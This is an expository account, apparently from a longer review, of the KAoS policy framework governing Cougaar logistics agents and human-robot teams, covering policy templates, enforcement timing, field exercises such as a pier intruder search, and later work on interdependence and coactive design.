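An administrator who wants to stop two agents from communicating thinks of this as one rule. KAoS needed four policies, because a message has a sender and a receiver and could travel in either direction:

1. A may not send messages to B.
2. A may not receive messages from B.
3. B may not send messages to A.
4. B may not receive messages from A.

A policy template let the administrator state the rule once, by choosing A and B in a form, and then generated the four prohibitions. Bradshaw and colleagues describe templates as a way to define policies in terms closer to the application, so that the people writing them don't need to know how the platform divides up an action.

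The first and fourth prohibitions cover the same messages, as do the second and third. On an intact system, one from each pair would be enough. The other two matter if one end fails. If an attacker takes over A's machine and disables its guard, A can send prohibited messages, but B's guard still blocks them.

The duplication also makes the rule harder to undo by hand. If an administrator deletes the first three policies and overlooks the fourth, B can send orders to A but never gets an answer. A's guard would report that A is allowed to reply, so the administrator might spend a long time looking for a network fault. Having the template remove all four policies together would be safer.

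If the template accepts classes of agents as well as individuals, a rule about groups needs no more policies than a rule about two agents. To separate a community of 20 transport agents from a community of 30 supply agents, an administrator could replace A and B with the two communities and still need only four prohibitions. Naming the agents individually would require 2,400 prohibitions, four for each of the 600 pairs.

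### Policies that follow operating conditions

For rules that should apply only at certain times, KAoS used a condition monitor in UltraLog. The monitor proposed adding or withdrawing policies as operating conditions changed, and the policies themselves did not refer to those conditions.

UltraLog already had a similar mechanism for adjusting agents. Helsinger and colleagues describe an Adaptivity Engine that took measurements at regular intervals, looked up the current situation in a playbook and made the change listed there. One sample entry switches a component to a different operating mode when the processor is busy and planning is falling behind. Another establishes a policy when the military threat level reaches 3.

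Suppose administrators want to keep outside contractors from using servlets at threat level 3 or above. When the level rises from 2 to 3, the condition monitor proposes the ban. KAoS then has to check the ban against the policies in force and distribute it, as it would a policy written by a person. When the level falls below 3, the monitor proposes withdrawing the ban.

Treating the change as a proposal lets KAoS catch a contradiction before the ban takes effect. But if the ban is first proposed during an alert and some contractors have a standing permission of equal rank, someone may have to decide which policy takes precedence while the contractors still have access. An administrator could avoid this by testing the ban against the existing policies before an alert occurs.

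This method works well for a threat level, which changes rarely, but processor load can cross a threshold many times a minute. If the monitor proposed a policy whenever load rose above 80% and withdrew it whenever load fell back below, KAoS might still be distributing one change when the next arrived. The usual remedy is to set two thresholds, such as adding the policy at 90% and withdrawing it at 70%. The 2008 version of KAoS largely avoided the problem by letting the guard check the condition itself, so the policy could stay in place.

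### How fast it ran

Uszok and colleagues reported in 2004 that KAoS enforcers got an answer from the guard in less than a millisecond on average. They also reported that committing a policy change, checking it for conflicts and distributing it took a few seconds in UltraLog, which had over a thousand agents and hundreds of policies.

By a rough calculation, even checks as fast as the first figure suggests could take up noticeable processor time in UltraLog. Suppose each of the 1,092 agents sends ten messages a second and KAoS checks every message at both ends. That makes 21,840 checks a second, or about 257 on each of 85 machines. At a full millisecond each, the checks would take about a quarter of one processor's time on every machine. If UltraLog then lost 38 machines, roughly the 45% it was designed to withstand, and restarted all the agents on the remaining 47, the share would rise to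 almost half.

The average also doesn't show how much the times varied. If 99 checks in 100 took half a millisecond and the other took 40 milliseconds, the average would still be below one millisecond. Some variation seems likely, since a check that had to query Cougaar for a community's current members would take longer than one that used a stored list. Uszok and colleagues don't report the variance, workload or hardware for these timings. They also give no figures for a comparison system, such as the same agents with the access rules written directly into the binders, so readers can't tell how much time the ontology-based approach added or saved.

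The few seconds needed for a policy change depended heavily on the speed of the theorem prover. Jung and colleagues gave 340 milliseconds as the usual upper limit for adding a policy. At that rate, the prover would need about 1.4 seconds to add the template's four prohibitions one after another. An administrator would hardly notice the delay, but a condition monitor that proposed ten such rules at the start of an attack, each with four prohibitions, might wait 14 seconds for the prover alone.

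It is also unclear whether the team measured these updates on an intact network. When machines fail, agents restart elsewhere, and the guards there may need policies they lack. KAoS would then have the most policies to distribute when the network was most damaged.

### What UltraLog's tests could show about KAoS

UltraLog measured its success with a single survivability score, calculated from many smaller measures. Helsinger and colleagues print the weights in use in November 2003. Capability counted for 58% and performance, meaning speed, for 42%. Planning made up 71% of the capability part, with confidentiality and accountability making up the other 29%. Multiplying the weights gives each component's share of the whole score:

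| Component | Calculation | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness and correctness of the plan | 0.58 × 0.71 | 41% |
| Time to compute the plan and present information | 0.42 | 42% |
| Confidentiality and accountability | 0.58 × 0.29 | 17% |

KAoS had its most direct effect on the last component. Two of its measures cover user actions that break policy and whether the system records them. Together they make up a third of the component, about 5.5% of the whole score. UltraLog could therefore have scored well even if its access rules had done very little, so a good overall score would be weak evidence that KAoS worked.

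The indirect effects could have been larger, because an intruder who could write to a depot's blackboard might ruin the plan, and preventing that would also protect the 41%. But several other parts of the system protected the plan too. Alongside policy-based control of access to servlets, messages and blackboard objects, Helsinger and colleagues list automatic recovery of lost agents, load balancing, and encryption of messages and files.

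The weights also show how automatic adjustment could work against security. The measure of how much data was exposed in transmission, presumably to an intruder, had a weight of 31% within its component, or about 5% of the total. Speed had eight times that weight. Helsinger and colleagues wanted the system to make trade-offs when it ran short of resources, and a controller that simply maximised this score might drop encryption whenever the machines were overloaded. A commander whose deployment had to stay secret might prefer a late plan. A KAoS ban on unencrypted messages could limit such trade-offs, provided the condition monitor was not authorised to withdraw it.

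The government planned for hostile testing from the beginning. In its UltraLog solicitation of July 2000, posted on samdaily.us, it sought "Technical and Survivability Red Teams", groups hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses, to assess the logistics agents' vulnerability to information warfare and physical attack. This would have been a much harder test for KAoS than the coalition's scripted attack. However, the solicitation is evidence only of what the government wanted, not of how KAoS performed.

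Isolating the effect of KAoS would have required running the same attacks with and without its enforcement. Comparing the forbidden actions that succeeded in each run would have shown what the policies prevented, and comparing planning times would have shown how much the checks slowed planning. The 2004 timings address only part of the second comparison.

Cougaar outlived the programme as open-source software and, as Carrico and Greaves recount, eventually as a commercial product. Wider adoption was slow, and *Darpa's Crisis Code* (2005), an article published after Hurricane Katrina, expressed regret that the software was not more widely used. It reported a former Cougaar programmer's view that a system designed to survive a bombing should handle a flood similarly, which was a reasonable expectation but not a test result. None of this shows whether later users of Cougaar also used KAoS.

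### Rules that disable the system

The work on Cougaar also showed that overly strict rules could disable basic functions. A badly written prohibition could do more damage when KAoS governed more of the infrastructure.

In the fuel example, a ban that kept the depot's agent out of the naming service could prevent other agents from finding it. A ban on reading the blackboard would leave the depot's plugins with nothing to do. Neither ban would necessarily crash a program, but the plan would lack fuel for one battalion. Among 250,000 elements, people might not notice the omission until the battalion ran out.

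Conflict checking doesn't catch such bans, and administrators can easily overlook the operations the platform carries out for the agents. Someone writing a rule about logistics messages may not know about the naming service.

Automatic recovery could make such a mistake harder to diagnose. Suppose a new policy forbids an agent from sending any messages. The robustness software might treat the agent's silence as a crash and restart it on another machine, where the guard would receive the same policy and block its messages again. An operator could mistake this for an attack that was following the agent around the network.

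A ban that also covered KAoS's own messages would be the hardest mistake to correct. If it stopped a guard from receiving policy updates, an administrator could withdraw the ban in KPAT, but the withdrawal would never reach the guard. Someone would have to restart or repair that part of the system by hand. An administrator could reduce this risk by giving policy-update messages a permission that outranks every ordinary ban, and by testing each broad ban on a few agents before applying it to a thousand.

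## Teams of people and robots

Cougaar put every logistics agent behind the same binders, so the KAoS team could write its interception code once for the whole system. Robots from different manufacturers have no such common layer. The Pioneer and Evolution Robotics' ER-1, for example, take driving commands through different software interfaces, and neither interface uses the terms operators use to write policies.

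### A wrapper for each make of robot

An extension called KAoS Robot closed this gap by giving all robots one set of standard operations for common parts, such as a mobile base, a sonar or a camera. For each make, a developer wrote a thin adapter that connected the standard operations to the manufacturer's own. By 2006, when Johnson and colleagues described the design, several popular platforms had adapters, including the Pioneer and the ER-1. A command to drive forward five metres took this route:

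1. An operator's interface, another agent or the robot's own planning software issued the command in the ontology's terms.
2. The wrapper looked for current policies on that type of action. If there were none, it passed the command on without significant delay.
3. If there were any, the robot's guard checked the command against them.
4. The adapter turned a permitted command into calls to the manufacturer's software.

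The developer had to describe in the ontology only the robot actions that someone might want to restrict or require. The standard operations were also useful apart from policy, because a search routine written for them would run on any robot that had an adapter.

Like any enforcer, the wrapper could check only commands that passed through it. Connecting a new make of robot therefore meant writing an adapter and ensuring that nothing on board bypassed the wrapper.

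Each policy check took "on the order of ten milliseconds", according to Johnson and colleagues. A robot moving at one metre a second covers a centimetre in that time, which hardly matters when an operator has sent it across a yard. The delay would matter much more when a program is keeping a robot balanced. If the program corrects the motors 500 times a second, one check would last as long as five corrections. The team left such control loops outside the policy system, along with those that steer around moving obstacles. A policy could still change a loop's settings, such as how far the robot should stay from an obstacle.

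This division leaves a gap at the edge of a forbidden area. A robot driving along the edge might swerve inside to avoid a truck, and the guard would not have checked the swerve. An operator who needs the area completely clear would have to draw it somewhat larger than the space she wants to protect.

Johnson and colleagues argue for checks outside a robot's own code by citing an unmanned aircraft accident that followed an unintended command to taxi at 155 knots (287 kilometres an hour). The operators knew the speed limit for taxiing, but the aircraft's software did not include it. A policy could have added the limit without changing that software, if somebody had built a wrapper for the aircraft and thought to write the policy.

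### A picture for an astronaut

The team's project for NASA simulated the exploration of Mars, with an astronaut on a practice spacewalk and two robots nearby. The astronaut asked one of the robots to take a picture of him. The robot was out of range, and a policy forbade it to move because of an earlier assignment, so the request failed.

The failure triggered two obligation policies. One required the robot to notify the astronaut. The other required it to try to hand the task to something else with the right capabilities, after checking that the astronaut agreed. The second robot took over, and another obligation made it beep before it moved.

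KAoS could not generally recognise when a series of permitted steps amounted to a forbidden action. The astronaut's picture was an easier case because one forbidden step made the whole action impossible, so nobody had to work out beforehand that a ban on movement also ruled out pictures of distant people.

A robot that discovers a ban partway through a task may be left with the task half done. If asked to bring a rock sample to the base, for example, it might pick up the sample and only then be refused permission to move. Johnson and colleagues pointed out that planning software could check the policies in advance and avoid attempting actions that would fail.

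The robots needed only three behaviours: moving, beeping and taking a picture. Policies created by the operator made the teamwork decisions, such as requiring delegation, although the developers credit them with all the teamwork. Code in the infrastructure had to carry out these decisions by finding a robot with a camera, asking the astronaut and passing on the task. Developers could write this code once instead of building it into each robot.

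### Four robots and a landing lane

The Office of Naval Research sponsored an exercise in which one person managed four Pioneer robots. Their task was to find a clear lane of approach for an amphibious landing. The robots divided the work among themselves and kept each other informed, while the person communicated with them through a dialogue system.

A policy required a robot to get help when it could not classify an object well enough. The operator could limit a robot's authority to classify objects by itself, and relax the limit as she came to trust its judgement. If one of the four robots performed worse than the others, she could restrict only that one.

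Such limits take up the operator's time. If each robot finds 15 objects an hour and has to ask about a third of them, four robots produce 20 questions an hour, or one every three minutes. A stricter limit that made them ask about two thirds would produce 40. Only one person answers the questions, so at some point asking about one object delays the search for all the others. Johnson and colleagues do not report how many questions the robots asked in the exercise.

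The exercise also included the closest match in the field to the rule that keeps robots out of an area for an afternoon. Once the robots had found a clear lane, the plan called for a staging area for the landing craft, where passing robots would have been a hazard. The operator declared the area forbidden during the run, when the robots still had to return, and they drove around it.

Blocking the command would only have stopped the robot at the edge of the area, so some component must also have chosen another route. The developers attribute the whole change to the policy infrastructure and say that no robot's own software was changed, but they do not explain which component planned the detour. This matters to anyone who wants to repeat the exercise with other robots, because a robot without a suitable route planner would obey the ban but fail to return home.

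### Two people and five robots on a pier

The largest exercise took place on a pier at the naval air station in Pensacola, where an intruder was hiding among buoys, pallets and small structures. A Commander directed the search from a place without a view of the pier. A Lieutenant worked alongside the robots with a laptop in his backpack and a head-mounted display. Four of the five robots were Pioneers with various combinations of cameras, sonar and lasers. The fifth was the tBot, which IHMC had built for difficult terrain.

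*Progress Appraisal as a Challenging Element of Coordination* (Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2008) counts seven robots because it includes an unmanned aircraft and an unmanned boat. It also describes a wider mission, in which the team surveyed the port for explosives, underwater obstacles and armed resistance before detecting the intruder.

A fence ran along one side of the pier and water along the other, so the intruder had two ways out. The Commander formed two teams by speaking to the system. Each had two robots, with one team led by one of its robots and the other by the Lieutenant. The tBot was on neither team. The Commander marked an area on a map, assigned each team a side to secure and asked to be told when each was in position. The dialogue system turned this last request into a new obligation policy, which required the leader of the robot team to report on arrival.

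Other policies in the exercise applied to the network that carried the messages. Johnson and colleagues (2008) give the example of a person driving a robot by remote control, who could receive more video frames per second than someone only watching the same camera. Such a rule depends on the state of the network and each person's current role.

#### The team's standing rules

Feltovich and colleagues list five sets of policies for the exercise, 16 policies in all:

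| Policy set | General rule | Exceptions and additions |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | A robot must confirm that it has accepted a command | It need not confirm remote-control commands or questions |
| Progress reports | A robot must tell the requester when a requested action ends, whether it was completed, aborted or failed | It need not report when a remote-control command or an answer to a question succeeds. During continuous actions, it must report changes of status |
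| Notification of leaders | A robot must tell its team leader when someone of higher rank gives it a task, and when it starts or ends an action on its own initiative | None |
| Notification of peers | A robot must tell the other participants when a joint task ends, and its teammates if the team abandons its goal | None |
| Chain of command | A robot may not act on requests from just anyone | It may act on requests from its team leader or a higher authority, and on its own initiative |

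The two waivers of acknowledgement prevent too many messages from being sent. A person steering a robot by remote control might send a command every two seconds, and 30 confirmations a minute would soon become unbearable. The confirmations would also add little, since the person can see the robot turn. A question doesn't need a confirmation either, because the answer shows that the robot received it. The waivers took priority over the general duty to acknowledge, so KAoS could resolve the conflict automatically.

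The waiver for remote control depends on the type of command, not on what the person can see. The Lieutenant was usually within sight of his robots, but the Commander was not. If the Commander steered a robot whose video link had frozen, neither a confirmation nor live video would show that the command had arrived. A policy author could have used KAoS's spatial reasoner to limit the waiver to people with a clear view of the robot.

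Notifying leaders is useful when two people can command the same robot. The Commander could give a task to a robot on the Lieutenant's team, because the chain of command allowed requests from a higher authority. Without a notification, the Lieutenant would see his robot drive off for no apparent reason, and he might think it was malfunctioning or try to call it back.

#### The robot outside the Lieutenant's team

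The intruder was hiding behind obstacles with narrow passages between them. The tBot was the robot best suited to get through, so the Lieutenant tried to command it. The chain-of-command policies blocked him because he was neither its team leader nor a higher authority, and the system announced aloud that he was not authorized.

The Lieutenant then asked the Commander for permission. The Commander assigned the tBot to the Lieutenant's team, which made him its leader, and the robot could now act on his requests. He first directed it by voice, then used a joystick to get it past the obstacles and apprehend the intruder.

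Nobody had to write or change a policy to give the Lieutenant this authority. The rule referred to a robot's "Team Leader", and the Lieutenant became the tBot's leader when it changed teams. Joining the team also gave the tBot the team's other duties, including reporting to its new leader. Johnson and colleagues describe a similar rule that requires notifying the current supply clerk when someone uses the last of an item.

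The refusal kept the Lieutenant from taking a robot that the Commander might have needed elsewhere, but it meant the Lieutenant had to rely on the Commander to reassign it. If the Commander had been out of radio contact, the best robot for the job would have stood idle while the intruder looked for a way out. A policy could have let a team leader borrow an unassigned robot after a minute without an answer, but two leaders who had both lost contact might then have claimed the same one.

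### What silence means

When robots must report the end of every task, the lack of a report is also informative. If the Lieutenant has sent a robot to the far end of the pier and has heard nothing, he can assume that it is still driving, since it would presumably have reported arriving or giving up. Without the duty to report, he would have to keep asking, because a robot stuck behind a crate would be silent too.

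The strength of this inference depends on how often a report goes missing:

```
P(still driving | no report)  =  m / (m + (1 − m) × q)

m  =  the chance that the robot is still driving, before taking the silence into account
q  =  the chance that a report that is due does not arrive
```

Take 100 robots that each set out on the same trip. After ten minutes, 60 are still driving, 25 have arrived and 15 are stuck. With these invented numbers, *m* is 0.6, and the result varies as follows:

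| Situation | Robots not heard from | Share of them still driving |
|---|---|---|
| Robots have no duty to report, and none do | 100 | 60% |
| Robots must report, and every report arrives | 60 | 100% |
| Robots must report, and one report in ten is lost | 64 | 94% |
| Robots must report, but whatever stops a robot also cuts off its radio | 75 | 80% |

Losing an occasional message does little harm. The last case is worse because the missing reports come from the robots that need help. A flat battery, for example, stops both the wheels and the radio, so the Lieutenant would be most confident that all was well when a robot had failed completely.

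Feltovich and colleagues suggest three protections. First, the system could probe each agent at regular intervals. A missing reply would reveal a fault, while an answer would show that the radio was working at that moment, so the team could again learn something from an agent's silence about the task. Second, the team could have a backup means of communication. Third, every agent could have an agreed safe behaviour to fall back on if it lost contact.

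The safe response to a radio fault depends on the robot's job. Returning to base would suit an exploring robot, but if a robot guarding one of the two ways off the pier did the same, even a brief fault would open an escape route.

A robot's silence can also mislead when its radio works. Robots must report when they complete, abort or fail a requested action, but this rule doesn't cover a robot whose wheels are spinning in loose sand if its software still classes the action as under way. Feltovich and colleagues observe that machines often have extremely detailed data about their own internals but cannot determine what those data mean for the task ahead. They were working on ways for robots to report that they were struggling or delayed.

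Until then, a person had to notice that a robot was taking too long. This is easier if the person knows roughly how long the trip should take and what the robot should have passed by now. If a robot should reach a shed halfway along the pier within four minutes and has not arrived after seven, its requester has a reason to ask where it is.

### What people and machines need from each other

The developers drew on an account of joint activity by Herbert Clark, who studied how people use language together. In their version, the essence of joint activity is interdependence, in which what each party does depends on what the other does. For example, two robots that have to block two exits before a third begins to search need to coordinate, unlike a single robot searching a pier alone.

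They concluded that this kind of coordination needs predictability, common ground and directability. Predictability lets the Lieutenant rely on a robot to stay at the exit while he searches elsewhere. Common ground is knowledge that participants share and know they share, such as which side of the pier each team is guarding. Directability is the ability to change what others are doing, as the Commander did by moving the tBot to another team.

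Policies can support all these needs, but meeting one sometimes makes another harder to meet. Frequent reports maintain common ground but take attention away from the search. A strict chain of command makes robots more predictable but means fewer people can redirect them quickly.

Feltovich and colleagues mention "lively debate" among themselves about whether "team" is the right word and whether a machine can be a member of one. They used the word as a rough name for the kind of interaction they were aiming for. This caution seems right, since a robot that reports a failure because a policy requires it may have no information about why the failure matters to the person waiting.

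### What the field exercises left unmeasured

The exercises showed that the policies could work on real machines outdoors, over an ordinary wireless network, with rules that changed during the run. None of the accounts reports how long the team took to find the intruder, how many messages the robots sent, how often a report was missing or wrong, or how much of the operators' attention the robots needed. One person managed four robots in the landing-lane exercise, but the results do not show whether she could have managed eight or would have done better with two.

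The most important omission is a measurement of performance without the policies. The pier search needed two comparisons. Running it with the same robots but no duties to acknowledge or report would have shown what those rules contributed. To show what KAoS contributed, the developers could have built the same duties into each robot's own code, so that only the method of control differed. This second comparison would also have needed a rule change during the search, since the developers claimed easy changes as the main advantage of KAoS.

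Without such comparisons, a success on the pier has several possible explanations. The Commander and the Lieutenant may have coordinated well even without the policies, or the intruder may have been easy to find with that many cameras. The tBot's refusal is better evidence about the policies because their effect was directly visible. The system blocked the Lieutenant's command, and the same robot accepted his commands after the reassignment.

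### From autonomy to interdependence

Some of the same researchers later questioned the more general assumption that a team improves when its machines can do more by themselves. Sarter, Woods and Billings had earlier criticized much automation as "strong, silent systems". Such a system leaves its operator with too little to do when all goes well and too much when it suddenly fails. Making the machine more independent without making it more communicative could worsen both problems.

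Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and interdependence in human-agent-robot teams*, accept that automation often helps with small, simple tasks but argue that this does not necessarily carry over to more complex joint activity. Their experiment used Blocks World for Teams, a simulation in which players search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a given order. The players cannot see each other and can coordinate only through messages. They can also complete the task without coordinating, so researchers can see how much coordination helps.

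The experiment varied the software partner's autonomy without supporting interdependence. The researchers expected greater autonomy to relieve the person of some work but also to make the partner's activity harder to follow. As the task became more complex, the second effect could outweigh the first. For example, a partner that needs no instructions might go to fetch a red block without announcing it, and the person might spend a minute fetching another that nobody needs.

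This test was more controlled than the pier exercise because it changed one factor and looked at the effects on several aspects of performance. It was also much further from a real mission, and its authors acknowledged that the task was simple and simulated. They still expected the results to generalise eventually, partly because of their experience in the field. The test examined autonomy rather than KAoS policies, so it cannot supply the evidence about those policies that the exercises lacked.

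*Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, lists adjustable autonomy among existing approaches to cooperation between people and machines, alongside supervisory control and others. The article argues for making interdependence central to design instead. Adjustable autonomy was also the purpose of Kaa, so the group was moving away from an idea it had once built into KAoS.

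Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, present this approach as a way of designing support for interdependence. Its designers ask what each participant in a task needs from the others, using three relations: predictability, directability and observability, which means that others can tell what a participant is doing. Together these relations let people and machines establish common ground and maintain it. The pier exercise already contained something of each:

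| Relation | What the pier policies provided | What the robot's own design had to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | A duty to report when an action ended | A way to detect that the action had failed |
| Predictability | Rules on whose requests a robot could act on | Behaviour consistent enough for people to plan around |
| Directability | Authority for the Lieutenant after the tBot changed teams | Controls that let him switch from voice to joystick during the task |

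Interdependence was therefore already a concern before 2012. Of the 16 policies that Feltovich and colleagues list, 12 concern who must tell whom about what, and four concern whose requests a robot may carry out. The later work explains why those 12 policies were useful and gives designers a more systematic way to find others than waiting for confusion during an exercise.

Support for interdependence requires a revision to the policy-centred approach, because it depends on the robot's own software. KAoS was designed to control robots from outside their code, which is often enough for prohibitions. A guard can stop a robot at the edge of a staging area even if the robot's developer never considered staging areas. An operator can also write a policy that requires every robot to report when it is struggling, but a robot that cannot distinguish spinning its wheels from making progress cannot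 report the problem until someone changes its software.
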